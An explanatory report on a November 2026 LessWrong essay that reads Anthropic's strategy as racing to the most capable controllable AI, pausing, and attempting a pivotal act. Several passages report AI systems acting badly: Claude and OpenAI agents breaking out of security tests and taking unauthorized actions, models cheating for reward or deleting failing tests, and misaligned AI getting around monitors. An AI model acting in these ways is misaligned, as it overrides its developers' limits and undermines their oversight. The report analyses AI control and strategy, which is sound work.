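# "Comments on Anthropic's Strategy": the November 2026 LessWrong critique of racing to the most capable controllable AI and then pausing

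## What is this post, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) is a long essay criticizing Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Its pseudonymous author, CA23, posted it on LessWrong, a public forum whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since 2009. CA23 thinks Anthropic's conduct shows that it plans to race to "the most capable AI it thinks it can control", pause there for safety research, then build far stronger systems and gamble on one decisive use of them. The essay argues that this plan is "deeply flawed".

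LessWrong lists the essay as a 38-minute read. By 30 November 2026, a day after publication, it had a score of 111 and six comments, too few to judge its reception by. LessWrong scores add up readers' votes and give more weight to established members, so they are a rough gauge of what regular users like. *Against SURA* (2026), by Scott Alexander, which covers some of the same topics from a friendlier angle, scored 237 after it was posted on the forum on 31 October.

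CA23 first describes the strategy and gives six arguments for it. It then presents object-level criticism of the plan itself, such as whether Anthropic would be far enough ahead to pause, followed by meta-level criticism. On LessWrong, "meta-level" criticism usually concerns how people arrived at a plan, or whether anyone should trust them to carry it out. CA23 ends with recommendations for Anthropic and for its individual employees. This report's account of CA23's views is based on the opening paragraph and the outline down to point 2.1.1, which concerns the size of Anthropic's lead, and not on the body text, the rest of the outline, the footnote or the comments.

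### The date

CA23's post is dated 29 November, the day before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on slowing AI development. The post therefore cannot be a reply to the essay unless CA23 had seen a draft, and there is no sign of that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the date only as "November 2026", but two other sources place the essay on Monday 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, covered it for the news site Axios as an event of that day, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writing on 1 December for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, dated it to "yesterday".

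In Part 2, Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model and a trial waiting period before the company uses new frontier models to improve later ones. CA23 could not have taken either into account, so they are new evidence about its reading, not an oversight in CA23. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was already available and had called for a slower pace.

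### Anthropic and its rivals

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei and its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic (2026) describes itself as "an AI safety and research company". Scientific American reported that a 2026 funding round valued it at close to $1 trillion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. On 26 October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on Nasdaq.

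Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must therefore balance shareholders' returns against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. In other shareholder votes, the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the voting power once the shares are on sale, so ordinary shareholders will not be able to outvote them.

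Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument for running such a company is that a careful developer shows responsible practices are possible, and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei concedes that this effect is stronger for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic's closest rivals in December 2026 are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. The rivalry with OpenAI extends to the stock market. When Anthropic first filed to go public in June, analysts in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought that going first could be decisive, because investors might not want two such offerings at once. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are behind the American leaders. The size of that gap matters a good deal to anyone who proposes a pause. Lifland thinks that making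 the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

### Revealed strategy

The word "revealed" comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could look at what consumers buy instead of asking what they want. A shopper who takes basket x when basket y would have cost no more has revealed a preference for x over y. CA23 links the phrase "revealed strategy" to Wikipedia's article on this idea. An organisation's revealed strategy is likewise the plan its actions imply, whatever it says its plan is. For example, if an airline advertises that comfort comes first but adds a row of seats each time it refits a plane, its revealed strategy is to carry more passengers per flight.

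Samuelson's test is harder to apply to companies than to shoppers. It works only if the shopper could have afforded the option they passed up, and it is often hard to know which alternatives a company really had. Anthropic might train models quickly because it prefers speed, or because it believes that going slower would let someone worse take the lead. The test also covers only past actions. Anyone can see how quickly Anthropic releases models, but the pause and the gamble in CA23's account haven't happened yet, so any argument that the company will take those steps has to rest on what it says and what its position would push it to do.

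*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a LessWrong post from no later than April 2025, is an earlier outsider's reconstruction of Anthropic's strategy, similar to CA23's. In it, Anthropic would stay at the frontier, race to roughly human-level AI that can help with safety research, perhaps slow down briefly once its lead was more secure, then invent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and use it to solve problems. The author had seen no clear plan for what came afterwards and put a row of question marks there. CA23 gives a more specific ending, a pivotal act.

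### Leads, and burning them

A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match its best system. If one company finishes a model in January and its nearest rival has an equally good one in March, the lead is two months. Burning the lead means pausing capability work and spending those two months on safety while the rival catches up.

Alexander treats this as the fallback if the world fails to agree on a global pause. The advantage of pausing late is that researchers can use AI systems close to superintelligence to help with safety work. Alexander also measures a lead slightly differently, as the gap to the first company that does not take alignment seriously, because companies that do might agree to pause together. Suppose company A is one month ahead of B and three months ahead of C. If A pauses alone, it has one month before B catches up. If B pauses too, A has three months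 before C catches up.

The obvious danger of pausing is that a rival carries on. Anthropic has said that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

### Alignment and control

Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. For example, a coding agent told to get a program to pass its tests is misaligned if it deletes the failing tests instead of fixing the program. Control means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if its aims are wrong.

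When a developer can't tell whether its agent is aligned, it can fall back on control. It can run the agent on a machine with no internet connection, have a second model read every command, and require a person's approval before any change reaches the real product. If those measures work, a misaligned agent can waste some of the developer's time but can't do much worse. Control gets harder as agents become more capable, because they can think of more ways around these measures.

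CA23's opening leaves some doubt about how strictly to read "control". On a strict reading, Anthropic would stop once its barriers could no longer contain a hostile system. Amodei uses the word more loosely, writing that whether "we lose control of a model" depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful training is mostly alignment work. On this looser reading, Anthropic could stop much later, because a company that trusted its model's aims would worry less about the barriers.

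### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is AI systems designing and building their own successors. Lotz defines the full version as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Such a model would propose a change to how its successor learns, write the training code, run the training and test the result, and the successor would then repeat the process. The loop is not closed if a person still chooses the experiments and the model only writes the code. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as making "closing the loop" the core of its business plan.

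An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. Self-improvement leads to an explosion only if each generation of AI builds the next one faster. Suppose the first AI-built generation takes 12 months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. If r is 1, a new generation arrives every year and progress is steady. If r is 0.5, the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes 12 / (1 − 0.5) = 24 months.

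No real process would follow that sum to its end, because chips, electricity and slow experiments limit how quickly anyone can build a model. But the arithmetic helps explain why people who expect an explosion care so much about small leads. The first four generations take 22.5 months, and all the rest fit into the last month and a half. A developer that finished the fourth generation a month and a half before its rival could in principle run through all the remaining generations before the rival finished the fourth. If it paused, it would give up that advantage. CA23 writes that Anthropic would "finish" the intelligence explosion after its pause, so on this account the pause would come partway through the explosion.

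### Pivotal acts and existential security

A pivotal act is one decisive action, taken with very powerful AI, that stops others from building dangerous AI. A crude example would be a cyberattack that disabled every large AI data centre controlled by others. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* suggests a gentler candidate, having AI invent ways to make humans much smarter. Its author had thought of no other technology that felt plausible, and doubted that even this one would remove the need to stop reckless developers by other means. The author suggests that "pivotal process" may be a better name if many nations make the decision together. Even then, the act has to work against people, companies and countries that never agreed to it.

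How strong the AI would have to be is an open question. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee speaking in a personal capacity, suggested to the same author that moderately powerful AI might be enough to help with a pivotal act, and that success would leave more time to get superintelligence right.

Existential security is a lasting state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is very low. A pivotal act is supposed to help bring it about. The philosopher Toby Ord brought the term into wide use with his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Making the state last is the demanding part, because even a small yearly risk adds up. At a risk of 1% a year, humanity's chance of getting through a century without either outcome is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 0.01% a year, it is about 99%.

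A company releasing a safe model therefore falls well short of existential security, because another developer can release an unsafe one the year after. A treaty might be enough if its inspectors could catch any secret training run and it outlasted the governments that signed it. Nothing like that exists now, and CA23's first argument in Anthropic's defence is that existential security is very hard to achieve and very few people have laid out a full plan for achieving it.

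## What plan does the post say Anthropic is following?

CA23 describes the plan in one sentence, which contains six steps: Anthropic races, reaches the most capable AI it can control, pauses, uses that AI for alignment research, completes the intelligence explosion, and attempts a pivotal act. The AI's role in the research is an inference, since CA23 states only that Anthropic would use up its lead on alignment research. But if people were going to do that research unaided, Anthropic would not need to build its most capable controllable system first.

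CA23's sentence doesn't list what has to go right, but much of it is easy enough to work out, because each step has to produce something the next one needs.

### From the race to the pause

The plan requires Anthropic to pull ahead of its rivals, because a company that is level with its best rival has no lead to use up during a pause. Anthropic would have to stay ahead until it stopped, while selling models that its rivals can study. It would also need to have enough money and computing power by then to make use of the pause.

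The plan also assumes that at some level of capability, an AI is good enough at research to make a real difference to alignment but still weak enough for its developer to control. That may be false, because AI could get good at slipping past safeguards before it gets good at alignment research. A developer that stopped at the limit of control would then have a mediocre research assistant. The stopping point also depends on Anthropic's beliefs, since CA23 writes of the AI that Anthropic "thinks it can control". If Anthropic overestimated its safeguards, it would go past the real limit without noticing.

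Anthropic has to pause while its rivals carry on, and keep its staff and investors during the pause. It also has to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a rival that steals them has already caught up.

Anthropic has to use the pause to research how to make much stronger systems trustworthy, and people there then have to be able to tell whether the research has worked. Telling whether it has worked could be harder. If the AI produces a thousand pages of plausible argument for a new training method, somebody has to find any mistake in them, and a misaligned AI might have put one there on purpose.

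### From the pause to the pivotal act

When Anthropic restarts, its new method has to keep working for the rest of the intelligence explosion, because a flaw in one generation of AI can pass to all its successors. Suppose there are 20 generations to go and each has a 99% chance of keeping the aims its developers intended. If the chances are independent, the last generation has those aims with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 95% per generation, the probability is about 36%. Real generations wouldn't be independent, and later AIs might catch earlier mistakes, but the method would still need to work more than once.

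If all this succeeds, Anthropic will have an AI that is far stronger than anyone else's and still does what the company intends. For the pivotal act to work, the AI must be able to stop every other developer before any of them finishes a dangerous system, and the result has to last. CA23 calls this step a gamble. That seems fair even if every earlier step has gone well, because nobody can rehearse this one.

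### Why pause late?

Alexander favours a late pause because a developer can use a given lead only once, and a pause yields more research when its AI is more capable. Suppose the developer is two months ahead. If it pauses now, with AI that doubles its researchers' output, it gets four months' worth of research. If it waits until its AI multiplies their output by ten, the same pause gives it twenty months' worth.

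Pausing late also gives researchers better models to study, because some failures can't appear in weak models. For example, a model that can't tell when it is being tested can't behave well only during tests, so researchers can't use it to practise detecting that behaviour.

The AI most useful for alignment research is also the most dangerous. To do this research well, an AI has to write complicated code, plan long projects and understand how training shapes a model's aims. An AI with the wrong aims could use the same skills to get around its monitors or tamper with the training of its successor. Its developer can add restrictions, but these reduce the benefit of having waited. For example, if a person has to approve all the AI's commands, the research can go no faster than the person can review them.

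A late pause also requires good timing. Supporters of the idea, which was called a "surgical pause" in the 2023 debate about pausing AI, admitted that they might not know how close dangerous AI was or how big a lead the careful developers had. They proposed being conservative about both, which makes sense, but each allowance for error means pausing earlier, with a weaker assistant, or restarting sooner.

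### Plans A to D

The lettered plans in this debate go back at least to 8 October 2025, when the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt posted *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which ranks strategies by how much political will they need. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company has only its own lead of two to nine months, which it uses to work on misalignment before a quick and possibly "janky" handoff. A handoff means letting AI systems take over work and decisions from people, including the work of keeping later AI safe.

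Plan D is for a company whose leaders barely care, where a small team does what it can with a limited share of the computing power. For much the same situation, an earlier post, *Ten people on the inside*, recommended that staff at an irresponsible company focus on keeping it from causing a catastrophe, and that researchers develop safety techniques that need few resources in advance. Greenblatt also has a Plan E, for even less political will.

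In this scheme, the plan a company follows depends on its circumstances as well as its preferences. A company might carry out Plan C because it wants to race, or because it asked for Plan A and no government listened. CA23's sentence fits either case equally well.

Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that uses the same letters for its plans, with somewhat different meanings. Its Plan A is a deal in which the US, China and eventually most of the world delay superintelligence until 2040 and make AI research public. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it, they stressed that this was a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively.

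Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared the plans in a supplement. The table gives the figures reported in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). "Takeoff" is the time from an AI that automates coding to one capable of taking over. Lifland estimated this time and the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, assuming that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' odds that the plan happens at all.

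| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Verified slowdown | Countries agree to slow down, check on each other and open up their research | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: Sabotage China | The US sabotages China's programme and spends the wider lead on safety | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: Domestic regulation | Regulation and measures such as export controls buy time | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
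| C: Burn the lead | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety, without regulation | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: Race | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources on safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Between C and D, burning the lead adds roughly a tenth of a year (about five weeks) to takeoff, and the chance of avoiding takeover rises from 25% to 40%. Five extra weeks probably can't explain the whole increase. A company willing to burn its lead is presumably also more careful in other ways, so some of the benefit would come from having that kind of company in front.

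Another plan, Plan S, would halt frontier development for at least a few years. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

Alexander sorts these plans into two groups. Alexander's Plan A is any attempt at a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. People would use the time to research alignment, make humans smarter, or strengthen the pause so it could last indefinitely. Alexander's Plan C, the fallback, covers B, C+, C and to some extent D. Under this plan, the companies that take alignment seriously use up their joint lead, then release a superintelligence they hope is aligned, just before a racing company would beat them to it.

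The two plans need different preparations. For Plan A, it helps to warn the public, educate politicians and develop technology for verifying a treaty. For Plan C, it helps to persuade companies to take alignment seriously, to have the persuaded ones as far ahead as possible, and to make sure they have good alignment teams and actually stop when the time comes. These preparations conflict somewhat, because a careful company has to keep building more capable AI to stay far ahead.

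Alexander says Plan C was the earlier working assumption of the two. Until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for a race. ChatGPT then got the general public's attention, a pause began to look more achievable, and people moved their effort towards it. Alexander thinks they were right to do so, but that the shift has since gone so far that newer members of the community don't know anyone ever took Plan C seriously. Alexander still calls Plan C dangerous and defends it only for lack of a better fallback.

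CA23's version is narrower than Alexander's Plan C, which allows for government sabotage, regulation and pauses by several companies at once. CA23 describes one company using up its own lead, and the closest match in the table is "Burn the lead".

### The Checklist

In *The Checklist* (September 2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, set out a plan with several of the same steps. Bowman wrote in a personal capacity, and nothing in the essay is a firm commitment by Anthropic. Bowman thinks most people there would disagree with at least a few major points, but the essay draws heavily on discussions across the company, and Bowman had permission to share it.

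Bowman divides the future into three "chapters" by how capable the best models are. The first is preparation, when staying close to the frontier is "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. A company that misses a big technical advance, or can't get enough computing power, loses most of its chance to contribute to safety. In this chapter Anthropic also has to get ready for the first AI that could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research. Bowman doesn't think that AI's alignment has to be perfect. Safeguards around it should prevent serious harm even if it is trying to cause some. An AI that is useful, not fully trustworthy and safely contained is very close to what CA23 means by the most capable AI Anthropic can control.

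In the second chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", automated researchers of roughly human ability do much of the work of aligning their far more capable successors, while people keep enough understanding of the work to judge how it is going. Bowman points out that by then the models available for study will be much closer to the ones that need aligning. Before the chapter ends, Anthropic must have "fully, perfectly" solved either the core of alignment or something almost as hard that rules out a catastrophic loss of control, such as corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). The chapter may end abruptly if AI-assisted research sets off an intelligence explosion. Throughout, Anthropic has to protect its model weights against the most advanced state-backed attackers, perhaps by cutting systems off from outside networks, which would slow its researchers.

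Bowman does discuss pausing, but as a response to inadequate safeguards. Anthropic would stop developing and deploying new frontier models until its safeguards were good enough, with no guarantee of how long that would take. In CA23's plan, the length of the pause depends on the lead, so the company restarts when the lead runs out, even if the safety problem is still unsolved. Bowman's rule would keep the company waiting in that situation, even though Bowman accepts that a pause could threaten its survival.

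The endings differ even more. Bowman's third chapter, in which AI is broadly superhuman, has no tasks because Bowman hopes Anthropic will have made its most important decisions by then. If big decisions remain, Bowman thinks the company should help pass them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well. *The Checklist* is decent evidence that a senior Anthropic researcher was thinking in 2024 about staying near the frontier and using controlled AI to align its successors, but it doesn't support the idea of a pivotal act.

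### Two months and six months

Alexander mentions two situations, a joint two-month lead and a single company's six-month lead, without working through either. For the joint lead, suppose companies A and B both care about alignment and reach max-controllable AI on day 0, while company C, which doesn't care about alignment, is 60 days behind. If getting from there to superintelligence takes each company 90 days at full speed, C will finish on day 150, so A and B can pause until almost day 60 and still finish first.

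That leaves no time for anything else. A and B will want to build more carefully than C, with extra tests between generations, so allow 14 days for that. If they also plan a pivotal act, they have to complete it before C has a superintelligence of its own, so allow another 14. The longest possible pause is then:

pause = lead − extra time for careful building − time for the pivotal act

For A and B, the pause is 60 − 14 − 14 = 32 days. For one company with a six-month lead, it is 180 − 14 − 14 = 152 days. The lead is three times as long, but the pause is almost five times as long, because the same 28 days are subtracted in both cases.

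Suppose AI makes reading, reasoning and coding ten times faster, but researchers still need three weeks for each experiment, in which they train a model with a new method, test it and work out what went wrong. In a 32-day pause, A and B get the equivalent of about ten and a half months of ordinary thinking, but they can complete only one experiment and start a second. They can run many side by side, but if a method fails, they won't have time to fix it and test the repair. The company with 152 days gets about four years' worth of thinking and can run seven experiments in a row, so it can learn from several failures.

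A and B have the advantage of two teams and two stocks of chips, and they can check each other's results. But unlike a single company with six months, they depend on each other. If B secretly restarts on day 10, A has no lead over B and may not find out until B has pulled ahead.

Shorter windows quickly become hopeless on these assumptions. *What's the short timeline plan?* describes a hypothetical AI company that expects human-level AI by 2027 and refuses to delay by more than three months. Its author offered suggestions for such a company but thought they were nowhere near sufficient. If those three months were also the company's lead, it could pause for 62 days, which is not quite enough time for three full experiments. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company has two strong competitors only one month behind, and a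 30-day lead would allow a pause of two days.

The 14-day and three-week figures are only illustrative, and a better-informed guess could change the results a lot. Theft or rivals speeding up by copying published work would shorten the pause, while other careful companies joining in would lengthen it.

### What CA23 adds

Racing, pausing late and having AI do the alignment research were all familiar ideas by November 2026. CA23's main addition is the pivotal act at the end.

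Under the older plan, being first helps only if A and B's system can do something about C's. If A and B release an aligned superintelligence the day before C releases a misaligned one, the world has both. A pivotal act is one answer, since it would stop C from finishing, but allowing time for it shortens the pause, from 46 days to 32 in the example above.

Other answers are less drastic. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If he's right, many defenders might cope with C's system without anyone stopping C. Greenblatt's Plan C ends in a handoff, and Bowman wants legitimate institutions to decide. A company could follow CA23's first four steps and then choose any of these, so even proof that Anthropic was racing towards a late pause wouldn't show that it planned a pivotal act.

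Some critics suspect Anthropic of planning a handoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, asks how far Anthropic's plan amounts to its own AIs taking over the world for good reasons. That differs from a pivotal act, in which people could use AI for one decisive purpose and remain in charge afterwards. Amodei has rejected the accusation that he wants humans to surrender control to AI, and Mowshowitz confirms that this matches Amodei's other public statements. But Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies have no better ending in mind and hope to work one out later with the help of wiser AIs. If that is true of Anthropic, its plan is less definite than CA23 says.

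Amodei's description of Anthropic's strategy conflicts with CA23's at the first step. He writes that the Race to the Top doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

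## Do Anthropic's words and actions support this reading?

Amodei's denial is weaker evidence against this reading than it seems, because he is explaining what the phrase "Race to the Top" means. A company could run the race he describes while also trying to reach very powerful AI before anyone else.

### The Race to the Top

In Part 2, Amodei traces the doctrine to a belief he held before Anthropic existed, that the size of the risk depended on how people built AI. Rivals could copy Anthropic's published safety techniques and the practices that attract staff, and the company's detailed analyses of what could go wrong would help the public oversee the industry.

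Amodei's main example of how this copying happens is recruitment. When candidates join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about the practice, because candidates know that Anthropic hires for cultural fit and some may praise the practice to get the job.

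None of this strictly requires a lead. Amodei writes in a footnote that the Race to the Top "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't in front. In an October public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, he says the Race to the Top's forces are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier" (reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). But a company can be at the frontier while level with its rivals. The doctrine therefore gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep up but a weaker reason to take the lead that CA23's plan requires.

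Anthropic has also said things that are harder to reconcile with this. After the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, that explains well why a company would race. Calvin included the remark in his list of complaints, and Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled it better.

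Amodei is also much less opposed to racing between countries than between companies. One of his reasons for not stopping is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That is an argument for someone to build it first on behalf of the democracies, and Anthropic is one of the few companies that could.

### Slowing down, on conditions

In Part 2, Amodei calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both "infeasible and undesirable". Besides the worry about authoritarian states, he points to AI's benefits and to his belief that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He wrote this in the same essay that announced a training delay, so he is presumably rejecting a halt across the whole field, not the pause CA23 expects, in which one company stops for a few weeks to do alignment research.

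Lifland disagrees with him even about the wider halt. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious about a deal. It wants developers to resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

Amodei prefers the word "pacing", which he defines in the September essay as slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. He says it doesn't mean halting training. Two things had changed his mind about speed. Since roughly the summer, AI had been improving drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

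The September essay proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei says it has since begun working with such evaluators.

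Amodei's explanation of the timing is the part that best supports CA23. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone much, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Alexander makes much the same argument for pausing late.

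But Amodei wants far more time than Anthropic could gain by pausing until its competitors caught up. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wants the slowdown coordinated so that developers don't lose commercial advantage and the US doesn't lose its lead. Judging only by his words, a pause that used up Anthropic's lead would be a poor substitute for his plan. It could still be his fallback if governments don't act, but he hasn't said what he would do then.

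Anthropic had earlier stated its terms for joining a full pause. In the company's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro warned that AI able to design its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this means that both the US and China would have to take part, with effective verification.

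Those terms are very demanding. In a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations discusses, Anthropic itself pointed out that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". It also noted that inspection regimes for earlier technologies took decades to build. Nolan thought a coordinated pause was unlikely with three of the main companies preparing to go public, and mentioned observers who suspected Anthropic of stirring up hype before its own share sale. In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model without guaranteed safeguards, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop alone.

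So the June statement is weak evidence about Anthropic's strategy. A company that wanted to race could safely offer to stop on terms nobody could meet, and a company that sincerely wanted a pause would ask for the same terms if it feared that pausing alone would give the lead to someone worse.

### Pauses and releases

Anthropic's first publicly announced training pause of the year followed several accidents. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in another test, in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed poor operational security and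 two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Anthropic and OpenAI both suspected that this kind of training was part of the problem, because a model can learn to get its reward by cheating. Anthropic also built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had moved about 150 product engineers onto security since April. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that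 Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

According to CA23, Anthropic races "as fast as possible" to the most capable AI it thinks it can control. The August pause is compatible with that, because even a company racing to build controllable AI has to stop and repair its controls if its models keep getting out of their tests. OpenAI, which has a different public philosophy, had just paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. In September, Lotz reports, it delayed training its most powerful models after one got around its safeguards and onto the internet. Since two rivals reacted so similarly, imitation and alarm are at least as likely explanations as any long-term plan.

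Staff also applied pressure. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Amodei, Clark and Kaplan signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Some in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that ad hoc decisions weren't enough and the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

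In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a LessWrong post of 28 September, rahulxyz (2026) complains that the labs agreed to pace the frontier and then released models, including Claude Opus 5.5, that seemed to beat their own best results. rahulxyz also cites an old podcast interview in which Amodei said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations'. In 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed that it beat GPT-4, people on LessWrong were already asking what had become of that idea. rahulxyz concludes that the public should ignore what the labs say about AI risk.

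Amodei's current position is plainly different from the one he described on the podcast, and the contrast is damaging. The complaint about September is weaker. rahulxyz says the companies have done "approximately zero things" resembling pacing since their leaders signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced training pauses by the time of that comment. Amodei had also warned that progress would "still seem fast". A company can therefore release a stronger model without breaking its word on pacing. This is convenient for Anthropic, because outsiders can't tell from its releases whether it has slowed down.

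Anthropic then took a larger step and delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of Part 2 in which Amodei says the company decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

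According to Amodei, no accident prompted the delay this time. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, but the company hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought the claims overblown. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

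Accounts differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while the passage on LessWrong mentions only pretraining. The difference matters for CA23's reading because a company can hold back a release and keep using the model internally to build the next one, which would slow its customers more than its research.

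### What would tell the two readings apart?

This report calls CA23's reading "race, then burn the lead". The main alternative is that Anthropic wants to stay at the frontier and use its position there to slow everyone down. One reason a company might want this, given in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, is that staying at the frontier gets it "a seat at the table" when governments decide on AI policy.

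*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a good way to compare such readings. Its author asks Anthropic's staff how likely the company's whole record would be if its leaders cared most about winning the race, and how likely it would be if they were trustworthy. A fact that is about equally likely in both cases should barely change anyone's mind.

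Suppose someone initially thinks the two readings are equally likely. If frequent frontier releases have a 95% chance under the first reading and a 90% chance under the second, seeing them raises the probability of the first only from 50% to about 51%. If some other action has a 20% chance under the first and a 60% chance under the second, seeing it lowers the probability of the first from 50% to 25%.

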